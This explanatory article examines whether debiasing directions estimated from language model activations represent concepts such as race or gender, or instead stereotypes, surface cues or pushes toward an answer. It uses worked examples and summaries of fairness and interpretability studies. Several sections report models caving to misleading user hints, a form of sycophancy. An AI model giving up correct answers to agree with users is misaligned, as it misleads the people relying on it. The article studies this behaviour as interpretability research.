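# Whether debiasing directions in language model residual streams encode interpretable concepts

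## What a debiasing direction is and where the idea came from

A debiasing direction is a vector (a list of numbers) that researchers estimate from a language model's internal activity and use to make the model's decisions less biased. While the model runs, they shrink, remove or reverse the part of its internal state that lies along that vector. They don't change the prompt or the model's weights.

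The standard modern example comes from Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They had language models screen résumés that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or gender. Once the prompt contained realistic detail about the company, interview rates for the groups differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates, even though the prompt told the model not to discriminate. In four models whose internals they could inspect, they then computed one direction for race and one for gender and neutralised both. The gap fell below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%, but this does not show whether the race direction represents race.

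### The residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector called its embedding. Almost all current language models are transformers, which then pass these vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP, which processes each position separately.

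No layer overwrites the vector it receives. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, each layer adds its output to a running sum:

vector after layer n = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer n

This sum is the residual stream, and each token position has its own. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into probabilities for the next token. When the prompt asks whether to interview a candidate, that token is "Yes" or "No", so changing the residual stream at a middle layer can change the answer.

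An activation is the value of the residual stream for one input, at one layer and one token position. It consists of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Rotating the whole space, and the model's weight matrices to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so the individual numbers are not special. This is one reason researchers look for meaning in directions rather than in single numbers.

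### Projection, and three ways to change it

A direction is a vector of length one. The projection of an activation h onto a direction v is a single number that measures how far h extends along v. To compute it, we take the dot product h·v, which means we multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results.

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Let v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Suppose two résumés differ only in the name at the top, and the activation at some layer is (4, 2) for résumé A and (−2, 4) for résumé B. The projection of A onto v is 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4, and the projection of B is −2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 2. Changing the name from A's to B's therefore lowers the projection by 2.

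Karvonen and Marks list three interventions that change this number. Steering adds a multiple α of the direction. Ablation subtracts the component along the direction. Affine editing sets the projection to a chosen value b.

| Intervention | Formula | Résumé A | Résumé B | Gap along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | (4, 2), projection 4 | (−2, 4), projection 2 | 2 |
| Steering, α = −3 | h + αv | (2.2, −0.4), projection 1 | (−3.8, 1.6), projection −1 | 2 |
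| Ablation | h − (h·v)v | (1.6, −1.2), projection 0 | (−3.2, 2.4), projection 0 | 0 |
| Affine editing, b = 3 | h − (h·v − b)v | (3.4, 1.2), projection 3 | (−1.4, 4.8), projection 3 | 0 |

Steering shifts both résumés by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. It can still change decisions, since later layers are not linear and a shift may carry one résumé across a threshold. It can also work if the researcher applies it only to inputs already known to be biased, but it is imprecise on a mixed stream of inputs. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) extracted gender vectors from eight language models. They warn that adding one fixed vector to every input may correct some too much and others too little. They instead scale the change by each input's projection, h + λ(h·v)v. Setting λ = −1 gives ablation. By the same formula, λ = −0.5 would halve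 the component and λ = −2 would reverse it.

Ablation and affine editing both close the gap, but ablation moves the projections to zero, which in the example lies well outside the range between the two résumés, while affine editing moves them to a neutral value b, here the midpoint, 3. Karvonen and Marks also set b to the midpoint between the two groups' average projections, and they applied the edit at every layer and token position. They chose the midpoint because ablation to zero damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. With the midpoint edit, those models kept working, though their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 1.1 and 3.7 percentage points. The two other models they tested, Gemma-2 and Mistral Small, lost less than half a point.

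### Before transformers: the gender direction in word embeddings

The method is older than today's language models. Its best-known ancestor is *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), which studied word embeddings trained on Google News articles. These embeddings gave each word a fixed vector of 300 numbers. Simple arithmetic on the vectors solved analogies, since the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" roughly equalled the difference between those for "king" and "queen". The same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", and "father is to doctor as mother is to" with "nurse".

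To find a gender direction, Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten word pairs, such as she/he and daughter/son, and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. A single pair would have been unreliable, because a word like "man" has other uses, as in "oh man!" and "man the station". They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, on the ten differences. One direction, which they named g, accounted for most of the variation, far more than the top direction would for ten random vectors.

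The debiasing step ablated the gender direction g from the vector w of each word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse". It subtracted the gender component (w·g)g and rescaled the remainder to length one. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", kept their gender component. A further step placed both members of a pair like "grandmother" and "grandfather" at the same distance from every neutral word. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped before the edit and 6% after it. "He is to doctor as she is to" returned "physician" instead of "nurse", and scores on standard tests of embedding quality barely changed. Benjamin Schmidt had independently proposed a simpler version in 2015, which removed several gender dimensions from the embedding altogether.

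In the 2016 study, Bolukbasi and colleagues also ran an early check on what such a direction means. Crowd workers listed words gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing". The researchers then sorted each list by whether a word lay closer to "she" or to "he", which gave the right gender for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped ones. This is decent support for the name "gender direction", but it is also a first sign of a problem, because the same contrast picked up the words' meaning and the prejudice about them almost equally well. Oddly, the words "male" and "female" both fell on the female side of g. The researchers speculated that the frequency of phrases like "male nurse" might be the cause.

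Research on concept erasure came between the work on word embeddings and the work on language models, as Karvonen and Marks describe in their account of the field. It aimed to edit a model's representations until no linear classifier could recover a protected attribute such as gender, a stricter goal than removing one direction. These methods were mostly used on word embeddings and on models that summarise a text in a single vector, and they needed dense labels. A modern language model has a separate activation for every token at every layer, and each depends on the surrounding text. Researchers therefore turned to a less demanding method, the difference of means. They run the model on two contrasting sets of inputs, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other.

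Bolukbasi and colleagues edited a table of word embeddings once, word by word, so they could leave words like "mother" and "queen" unchanged. An edit to the residual stream at every token position loses this selectivity, because it applies equally to sentences where gender is irrelevant and sentences that are about gender.

### Why the direction looks like a concept

The usual licence for reading meaning into these vectors is the linear representation hypothesis. In the informal wording of Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, it holds that "high-level concepts are represented linearly as directions in some representation space". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made the idea popular and gave it a definite form. Each feature i of the input has its own vector Wᵢ. If the features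 are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation is the sum

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

The features themselves may be complicated functions of the text. Only the last step, from features to activation, has to be linear.

Elhage and colleagues argue that directions are the natural format for storing information in neural networks, mainly because the networks consist mostly of linear operations. A transformer layer takes its input from the residual stream by multiplying it with a matrix, which amounts to taking many dot products, so a property stored along a direction is available to every later layer with almost no extra computation. They also note that anyone who says word embeddings have a gender direction is "implicitly making strong claims about the structure of network representations".

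If concepts are directions, as the hypothesis holds, then a debiasing direction seems to be the model's concept of race, because it separates Black candidates from White ones and removing it removes the racial gap. Karvonen and Marks mostly use the more careful phrase "race and gender-correlated directions". But they also found that directions computed from explicit signals, such as names, reduced bias when only a college affiliation hinted at race, and they took this to suggest that the directions capture something more fundamental. Cyberey and colleagues explicitly assume a simple setting in which gender may lie along a single dimension.

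Even if the hypothesis is true and concepts are represented as directions, it doesn't follow that a given direction represents a single concept. Under the sum above, the difference of means between two sets of inputs is also a sum over features, with each Wᵢ weighted by how much the average strength of feature i differs between the sets. If only race differs, the result is the race vector. If the names in one set are also rarer or suggest a different social class, the result is still a direction, but it combines those features with race.

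*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes research that takes a network apart to find out what each component does from research that starts with a human concept and looks for a matching component. Debiasing directions come from the second approach, so researchers name each one before anyone has examined it.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 2 new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and found that a substantial share assume the hypothesis without testing it, to justify linear methods. Known counterexamples rule out the strong version, that every feature is a direction. The weak version, that some features are directions, is hard to refute, so little follows from it about any particular vector. Lee and colleagues also stress that one can often read a property off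 the activations with a linear formula even when the model doesn't use that property to produce its output. Debiasing work tends to blur this distinction.

### Three kinds of bias

Researchers apply the method to three quite different problems, all under the name of bias.

Social bias is unequal treatment of people based on a protected attribute, a property such as race or gender that should not affect a decision. Karvonen and Marks studied this kind of bias in their hiring experiments.

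A language model that grades text shows judge bias when something other than quality affects its scores. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that score answers from 1 to 10. They call a judge unbiased if its average score stays the same when the wording or presentation of an answer changes but its content does not. Their changes included putting "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of an answer, or adding a note that 87% of reviewers found it unhelpful. Steering the judge one way along an estimated direction reproduced the biased scores on unaltered answers, and steering it the other way restored fair scores on the altered ones. Random vectors of the same length had roughly a tenth of the effect. One of the seven bias types they studied involves attributing the answer to an author from a particular social group, so judge bias and social bias can overlap.

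In the remaining problem, a model gives up a correct answer because the prompt contains a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer is B". In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) call the hint a "cue" and switching to the wrong answer it suggests "caving". Their other cues were a made-up earlier reply attributed to the model, a true but irrelevant remark about a wrong option, and a worked example with the wrong label. Chat-tuned models caved 4% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and the cue.

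"Bias" also has a technical sense in this literature, unrelated to prejudice. A bias, or bias vector, is a constant that a neural network layer adds to its output, like the b in Wx + b. Both senses can appear on one page, as when Karvonen and Marks call their neutral target value b a "bias term".

### A known effect and an unknown meaning

Researchers often choose these vectors by their results. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) takes the average difference between activations on prompts with and without a user's wrong suggestion. It then tries different layers, strengths and even signs for the intervention, and keeps those that most improve the correct answer's score relative to the suggested one's. This procedure doesn't require the vector to represent "the user has suggested something". Xu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. They claim that their direction is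 sufficient to control the judge's scores, but not that the judge normally uses it to produce them.

An experiment by Gupta and colleagues shows that a vector can strongly change a model's behavior even when it is unclear what the vector represents. They took a base model, which had no chat training, and a version of it fine-tuned as an assistant, and computed the average difference between the two models' activations at one layer. Adding this vector to the base model made it choose the hinted wrong answer on 87% of test prompts, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model. A random vector did not raise the rate. The vector may not represent sycophancy specifically, because it contains whatever fine-tuning changed at that layer. In a separate test, about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, were enough to make the model give in to hints in the chat format. The vector may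 therefore represent deference to the user, the habit of answering as an assistant, or something that has no name. The steered model was also less accurate, answering 40% of the questions correctly without any hint, compared with 79% for the fine-tuned model.

Researchers can measure how well a vector reduces bias, and the results are often good, but it is unclear what, if anything, the vector represents.

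## What would make the direction a concept, a shortcut or a mixture

Which property a debiasing direction tracks and how many directions carry that property are separate questions. People usually combine them by asking whether the direction is a real concept or a distributed shortcut. A model could encode race along thirty directions and the rarity of a candidate's name, which is a shortcut, along exactly one. So the number of vectors needed to remove a bias doesn't show whether they encode a concept or a shortcut.

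Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested separately whether a vector tracks only one concept and whether steering it changes only that concept. They generated about 380,000 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and ran them through two small language models. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. These rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Most features tracked only one of the four concepts, but most concepts were spread over many features, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them before its accuracy levelled off. Steering the best single feature for one concept also often changed the others. A vector that correlates with just one property can therefore still affect several when it is steered.

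### Tracking one property rather than another

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and also when bad light makes a horse look like one. Correlation alone doesn't settle whether the state stands for dogs or for dogs and badly lit horses. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It also applies to a direction that separates Black from White candidates by their names, because the projection onto that direction correlates with race, with names typical of a race, and with whatever else those names suggest. More résumés of the same kind won't settle which of these the direction stands for, since the properties vary together in them.

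One reply is that what a state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three criteria consistent with this view. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding mentions debiasing as work that implicitly makes claims about representation. The last criterion gives a usable prediction. If a direction represents race, then a White candidate whose name the model classifies as Black should have a projection onto that direction like a Black candidate's, and the model should treat the candidate as it treats Black candidates.

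*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation criterion. It also objects to defining a representation relative to a single task, because the resulting explanations lose generality. Generality seems like the right standard for judging claims about debiasing directions, because "this vector represents race when the model screens résumés" is a much weaker claim than "this vector represents race".

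*Use and usability* (Baker et al., 2026) sorts the scientific uses of "representation" into three levels: the system contains the information, the information is in a usable format, or later processing uses it. A classifier that predicts race from activations shows that the model contains the information, and a linear classifier also provides some evidence about its format. Only the third level, use by later processing, would explain a biased decision.

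*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature that does well on all of these criteria, which Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions, in several languages and in pictures, which shows sensitivity. It reaches its highest values only for that bridge, which shows specificity. When the researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, which shows a causal role. Beckmann and Queloz treat a concept as a single representation that unifies many manifestations of one thing. By that standard, a race direction should respond to names, college affiliations and plain statements of race.

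### Six readings of the same vector

The most natural reading is that the direction tracks the protected attribute itself, but it is almost as plausible that it tracks the stereotype attached to that attribute. A gender direction, for example, might track whether a text is about a woman, or how well the text fits common beliefs about women, such as that they sew or nurse. The two are hard to separate in the word lists used by Bolukbasi and colleagues, where one contrast sorted gendered words and stereotyped words almost equally well.

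The direction might also track a surface cue in the data used to estimate it. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a clear example from image models, which Erogullari and colleagues found using celebrity photographs. Beards and neckties both appear almost only on men in these photographs, and the vectors for "beard" and "necktie" pointed in nearly the same direction. Steering a generative model towards neckties also produced moustaches. High accuracy doesn't rule out reliance on such cues. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that classifiers for a concept often score well while relying heavily on features that predict the concept but aren't necessary for it.

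A debiasing direction may also push the model towards a particular output, such as "No" or a low score. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) built debiasing vectors from BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social bias, using pairs of prompts that differed only in the answer letter. In one example, steering changed Mistral 7B's answer from a person's name to "Can't answer". That is the less biased reply when the question gives too little information, but a vector for declining to answer would produce it too. Shuffling the answer letters doesn't fully prevent vectors from favouring one letter. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) split the desired answers equally between the options and still found vectors that worked better when the desired answer was A, or B, depending on the dataset. On some examples, the vectors had the opposite of the intended effect.

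Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, tested this reading. For each question, they measured how much probability the model gave each answer before any intervention. They then built a vector by subtracting the average activation on wrong answers from the average on correct ones, and added it to a Gemma-3 model on BBQ and a set of safety questions. The answer that already had more probability gained more from the vector, whether it was correct or wrong.

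Their experiments with classifiers support the same conclusion. They trained some only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which one the model gave more probability. On a science exam, these classifiers picked the correct answer 78% of the time for one Qwen model, against 50% for a baseline that used the answers' average log-probability. This is strong evidence about vectors built by contrasting answers, but it is less relevant to a vector built by contrasting names, although two groups with different interview rates will also differ a little in how far their activations lean towards "Yes".

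The vector may also be a mixture of several of these things. Or the intervention may reduce bias only as a side effect of disrupting the model, by pushing activations far outside their usual range. Karvonen and Marks saw such disruption when ablation to zero stopped their Gemma-3 models from giving valid answers.

The concept, shortcut and mixture readings predict different results in five kinds of test. Causal tests measure how decisions change when the projection onto the direction is changed, and transfer tests check whether that effect holds on new inputs. Content tests examine what the words or texts with extreme projections have in common. Selectivity tests measure what else the intervention changes, and dimension tests measure how many directions the property needs.

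| Reading | Causal effect | Transfer | Readable content | Selectivity | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected attribute | Same as changing the person's race or gender in the text | Holds for new signals of the attribute and new tasks | Names, pronouns, explicit statements | Spares stereotyped traits and other attributes | One or several |
| Stereotype | Also appears when the text gives the traits but not the group | Holds only where the same stereotype applies | Jobs, hobbies, character traits | Disturbs judgements of those traits; spares knowledge of the group | One or several |
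| Surface cue | Depends on whether the cue is present | Fails once the cue no longer goes with the group | Rare names, length, formatting | Disturbs other uses of the cue | Often one, but need not be |
| Push towards an output | Shifts answers for every group, and on unrelated questions | Reverses if "No" becomes the favourable answer | "Yes", "No", digits, refusals | Poor on any task with the same answers | Often one |
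| Mixture | Partial, and varies between inputs | Uneven | Several unrelated themes | Side effects on each ingredient | One vector that splits into several |
| Artefact | Random vectors of equal size do about as well | Depends on strength and layer | Nothing coherent | General damage to the model | No stable answer |

Almost every row allows some reduction in bias, so a reduction alone rules out very little. The dimension column is nearly as weak as evidence, which is why it is separate from the question of what the vector tracks. Failed transfer is also ambiguous, because the vector may have picked up a correlate, or the model may encode the same concept differently in different contexts. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and proposes a method that separates shared from context-specific components.

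A control is not very informative unless it closely resembles the real task. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added a concept's vector to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. A vector that simply made the model more likely to say "yes" could have been mistaken for detection, so they also added the vectors during unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no". The rate of "yes" didn't rise. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated this control on two other models and also found no general bias, but "yes" became far more common on absurd questions that resembled the original one. For a hiring direction, then, asking whether the candidate has walked on the moon would be a better control than asking whether Australia is larger than Asia.

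*MANCE* (2026), which studies how to erase concepts from representations of faces, tests selectivity by ranking the other labelled attributes by their correlation with the target attribute, such as "male", and checking separately whether the five most correlated and the five least correlated survive the erasure. A method may preserve the least correlated five but erase the most correlated five, in which case it has removed "male" along with attributes that usually accompany it.

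### A formal definition and a test

Fabien, a researcher at the AI auditing organisation SaferAI, gave a precise definition in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Cut the network after some layer L. A unit vector d encodes a concept at that point if the activation for every input x splits into two pieces,

activation(x) = c(x) + rest(x)

where c(x) is the component along d and depends only on the concept, while rest(x) is orthogonal to d and depends only on everything else. This makes two demands. Nothing except the concept may affect the projection, and the concept may not affect anything outside it.

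The two résumés from the worked example of projection show how demanding this definition is. They differed only in the name, with activations (4, 2) and (−2, 4), and the direction was (0.6, 0.8). Removing the components along that direction leaves (1.6, −1.2) and (−3.2, 2.4). If the direction captured everything the name changes, these remainders would be equal. They aren't, so by this definition the direction doesn't encode the difference between the names.

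Fabien's test checks whether the remainders matter to the output. Take two inputs that differ only in the concept, such as A = "but her favorite color is" and B = "but his favorite color is". Run both up to layer L, combine c(A) with rest(B), and let the network continue from there. If the definition holds, the output should match the output for A. The score uses the log-probability of a telling word, here "pink":

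success = (log p(mixed) − log p(B)) / (log p(A) − log p(B))

If "pink" has probability 0.01 after "her" and 0.0001 after "his", a mixed run that gives it 0.001 scores 50%.

Fabien applied the test to GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, using directions found from simple sentences like "She took her". Ordinary classifiers found directions that did almost as badly as the plain difference between the model's output vectors for "she" and "he". RLACE, which looks for the direction whose removal best stops linear classifiers from telling the two classes apart, did much better. Its direction also worked on the harder sentences about colours and, to some extent, in French, though its training data were all English. A direction that Fabien optimised for the patching test itself did slightly better still, though he later played this advantage down because RLACE's results varied between runs. The same optimisation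 didn't work well for American political parties.

So in the middle layers of GPT-J, a single direction carried much of the information the model used to continue these sentences, though it is less clear that this information was gender. A direction can get a perfect score even if it captures more than the concept, because moving extra information from A into the mixture doesn't lower the score. Fabien acknowledges this and checks for it by scoring each direction on unrelated concepts. But two of the harder tests, "her favorite color is pink" and "Arden loves to dance, but she", depend on gender stereotypes, so a direction that mixed gender with its stereotypes would pass them too. A successful patch may also work through a route the model doesn't normally use, which is known as the subspace patching illusion.

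In a later edit, Fabien wrote that he was less excited about the technique. The technique worked much less well on ordinary web text with pronouns and names swapped, where the difference of means worked reasonably well. More importantly for debiasing, ablating the gender direction didn't consistently reduce bias on gender-bias benchmarks.

### How a cue gets into the direction

A small example shows how a difference of means can violate both parts of the definition. Suppose activations have two axes. Axis a represents a protected attribute, with group A's texts at +1 and group B's at −1. A cue, such as a formal letterhead, adds 2 on axis s when it is present. The cue has nothing to do with the attribute, but in the researcher's sample it appears in 90% of group A's texts and 10% of group B's.

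Group A's average activation is (1, 1.8) and group B's is (−1, 0.2). The difference of means is (2, 1.6), or (0.78, 0.62) at unit length, so the direction leans well towards the cue. Ablating it has these effects:

| Text | Before (a, s) | After (a, s) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, no cue | (1, 0) | (0.39, −0.49) |
| Group A, cue | (1, 2) | (−0.59, 0.73) |
| Group B, no cue | (−1, 0) | (−0.39, 0.49) |
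| Group B, cue | (−1, 2) | (−1.37, 1.71) |

A pure attribute vector (1, 0) becomes (0.39, −0.49). More than a third of the attribute remains, and a text without the cue now has a value of −0.49 on the cue's axis.

Yet on the researcher's own data, the edit appears to have removed the bias completely. Weighted by how often each kind of text occurs, both groups now average (−0.49, 0.61), so the gap between them is exactly zero. The leftover bias appears only when comparing texts with the same cue, where the gap on axis a has fallen from 2 to 0.78. That 0.78 gap would return in the averages for any new data where the cue is equally common in both groups. The edit has also made the cue affect axis a, which it did not do before. The cue now lowers a text's value there by 0.98, so in any later layer that uses axis a, a formal letterhead will count as evidence about the attribute.

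If the cue is equally common in both groups of the original data, the difference of means is (2, 0), the direction is (1, 0), and ablation removes only the attribute. Balancing the data this way requires knowing about the cue. *ConceptBasis* (2026) notes that an "airplane" direction estimated from group averages also captures sky, and instead fits the directions for all labelled concepts together by regression. In the example, a regression on group and cue would recover axis a even from the lopsided data. But it would need a label for the cue, and often nobody has thought to label the cues that cause trouble.

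Training a classifier instead of subtracting averages doesn't avoid the difficulty. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) studied a similar case with one axis for profession and one for gender. They proved that a classifier trained to separate the genders by the widest margin can learn a direction tilted towards the profession axis, even when the gender axis alone would give perfect accuracy. This happens whenever profession also separates the genders among the texts closest to the boundary. Projecting out the tilted direction then mixes the two axes, and a profession classifier that had ignored gender becomes unfair. A drop in a model's performance after such an edit is therefore poor evidence that the model used gender, since the edit may have damaged the profession feature.

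Weaker correlations do less harm. In experiments by Mueller and colleagues, classifiers identified concepts about equally well until the correlation between two concepts in the training data passed 0.5, then got worse. The correlation between group and cue in the example is 0.8, which is above that level.

### Whether a concept needs a name

So far a concept has meant a property that people can name and that the model represents and uses in the same way across contexts. Naming depends on people, so a direction could encode a property that the model represents and uses consistently but that people can't name.

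Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that this is to be expected because humans and machines divide up the world differently. They cite work that took strategic ideas players had no established term for from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters. They also recommend new labels even where an old word seems to fit. For example, researchers gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a neuron that correlated with sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would add a subscript M, for machine, to "sentiment" as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways no one has checked. The same caution applies to the name "race direction".

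In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to the vocabulary of a small Gemma model and trained only its embedding, so that the model gave one-sentence answers when a prompt asked for that kind of answer using the new word. When asked for synonyms of the word, the model included "lack". They then asked the unmodified model for "a lack answer", and its average reply fell from 43 sentences to 16. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model that had never been given the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. "Lack" therefore had a consistent effect that an English speaker would not have guessed, although both models come from Google and the experiment was informal.

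One objection is that existing words are enough if the description can be long. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely grant this, but reply that long descriptions are awkward to use and combine. That awkwardness is acceptable when auditing a debiasing direction. No language has a word for "names common among Black Americans, when they appear at the top of a formal document", but one can collect examples and test whether the projection follows them.

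If we allow unnamed concepts, any puzzling vector could count as one. To keep the idea testable, researchers must be able to predict which new inputs will have high projections and how changing the projection will affect them. If a direction passes these tests, the model uses it consistently, whatever people call it. But a company that tells applicants its model no longer considers race is making a claim about race in the ordinary sense, and an unnamed concept that merely overlaps with race is not enough to support that claim.

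## Estimating the direction and what the estimate builds in

To estimate a debiasing direction, a researcher picks inputs to contrast, records activations at some token position and layer, and reduces them to one vector. Each of these choices can change what the vector represents.

### Which inputs to contrast

The most common contrast is between groups, such as résumés with names typical of Black and of White Americans. Swapping only the name on otherwise identical résumés keeps differences in education and experience out of the vector, but the vector can still include whatever the names suggest about class, age or region.

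Another option is to run the same input with and without a cue, for example a question with and without "I think the answer is B". The resulting vector represents everything the cue adds to the text, including the letter B, a first-person opinion and some extra words, and may have little to do with caving. For the model and cue with the least caving in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, about 96% of the pairs would come from questions where the cue didn't work. Adding an unrelated sentence of the same length to the prompt without the cue would at least cancel the effect of the extra words.

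To target the failure itself, one can put the hint in every prompt and compare cases where the model gave way with cases where it kept its answer. Both sides now contain the same kind of text, but not the same kind of question. Models presumably give way more often on questions they find hard, so the vector may represent uncertainty. One remedy would be to record each question without the hint as well, and compute

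(gave way, hint − gave way, no hint) − (held firm, hint − held firm, no hint)

where each term is an average activation. This removes what belongs to the questions and keeps the difference in how the hint affected them. If the activations come from the last token, though, the result still contains the answer the model is about to give.

### Using the model's answers as labels

In a group contrast, people decide which texts belong to which group, and the model may read the texts differently. Cyberey and colleagues therefore sorted texts by the model's own answers. They took sentences that ChatGPT had written about people with stereotypically male or female traits, asked each model which gender the sentence described, and started its reply with words like "The gender mentioned is". Each prompt got a score

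s = P(female words) − P(male words)

Prompts above 0.05 formed the female set, prompts below −0.05 formed the male set, and the rest counted as neutral. With h̄ as the average activation on neutral prompts, the female side of the vector is

v_F = [sum of s(h − h̄)] / [sum of s]

so a prompt with s = 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with s = 0.1. They computed v_M for the male set in the same way, rescaled both to length one, and took v_F − v_M. The rescaling matters, since without it h̄ would cancel in the subtraction.

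They then ablated the vector and measured what they call the bias score, the root mean square of s on new prompts. In Mistral Nemo, the score fell from 0.65 to 0.02, compared with 0.08 when they ablated a plain difference-of-means vector. The weighted vector did better in six of the eight models, tied in one and did slightly worse in one. But the prompts still asked which gender a sentence described, and the researchers had neutralised the explicit gender words in only half of the dataset. When a sentence says "she", a high s is the correct answer. A score near zero therefore means that the model has partly lost the ability to report gender, which is different from losing a prejudice.

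The method also makes it more likely that the vector is simply a push towards one word or the other, since it is built from the probabilities of "female" and "male", recorded just before the model produces one of those words. Some of the evidence suggests that it is more than that. When Qwen-1.8B was asked what a named person does for work, with no gendered words besides the name, feminine names had positive projections, masculine names had negative ones, and neutral names were generally closest to zero. Ablation also narrowed most of the gaps in how often the model gave men and women job titles such as "nurse".

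The neutral point was less stable than the direction. On a pronoun-completion task, the same model's projections correlated at 0.82 with its preference for "she" over "he", but most of them lay too far to the female side. Strengthening the edit didn't help, but the edit worked once the researchers subtracted the average activation of a third of the new examples.

### A race vector from two dialects

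The same group later used this method to audit models for bias in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026). They built a race vector from texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. Some were tweets with human translations, and others were instructions machine-translated into African American Language. To audit a decision, they removed any mention of the attribute from the prompt, moved the activation to a neutral point along the vector, and then added the vector at strengths from −1 to 1. They measured bias as the slope of the model's output against strength.

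It is unclear whether this vector tracks race, dialect or register (how formal a text is). Tweets are informal, and someone translating them into mainstream English will probably tidy up slang and spelling along with the grammar. New texts could show which of the three the vector tracks. A sentence in standard English whose writer says she is Black should have a high projection only if the vector tracks race. A slang-filled message from a White teenager should have one only if it tracks register. A formal speech in African American Language should have a high projection if the vector tracks race or dialect, but not if it tracks register.

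As a partial check, the researchers built a second vector from texts by people who had written both as themselves and as someone of another race. They then asked models whether to convict a defendant, given one sentence the defendant had said. The table shows how much more often the models convicted Black defendants, in percentage points. The two steering columns give the slope.

| Model | Changing the dialect | Stating the race | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, identity vector | Cosine of the two vectors |
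|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 | 0.84 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 0.70 |
| Saul-7B (legal model) | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 | 0.58 |

The cosine is the dot product of two unit vectors. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine close to 0, so the two vectors share something more than dialect. It could be race, but it could also be a push towards answering "Black" rather than "White", because the method used the models' answers to weight the examples for both vectors.

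The signs are harder to explain. If the vector stood for race, steering towards "Black" should have the same effect as stating that the defendant is Black. It had the opposite effect in all four models. Steering matched the effect of dialect only in Saul. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the models often assigned a sentence to a different group from its label, which would explain why stating race and changing dialect gave conflicting results. Another possibility is that safety training has made models lenient when a prompt mentions race, and steering bypasses this effect. In that case the vector could still represent race, but showing this would require evidence other than these convictions.

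The audit has better evidence for its gender vector. Across four models, the projections of first names onto the vector correlated at 0.70 to 0.82 with the female share of Americans with each name. In a credit-scoring task, Llama-3.1 rated women as bad risks 0.69 points less often than men when the prompt stated gender, 4.26 points less often when it contained a strongly gendered name, and 5.11 points less often under steering. The researchers report this check only for gender.

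### Token position and layer

Most researchers record the activation at the last token of the prompt. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) does so "following prior work" and gives no other reason. The activation at a candidate's name mostly reflects which name it is. At the last token it also reflects the answer the model is about to give, so a vector estimated there is more likely to include a component that favours "Yes" or "No". Cyberey and colleagues estimate their vector at the last token but edit every position, which assumes that the direction means the same thing at every position.

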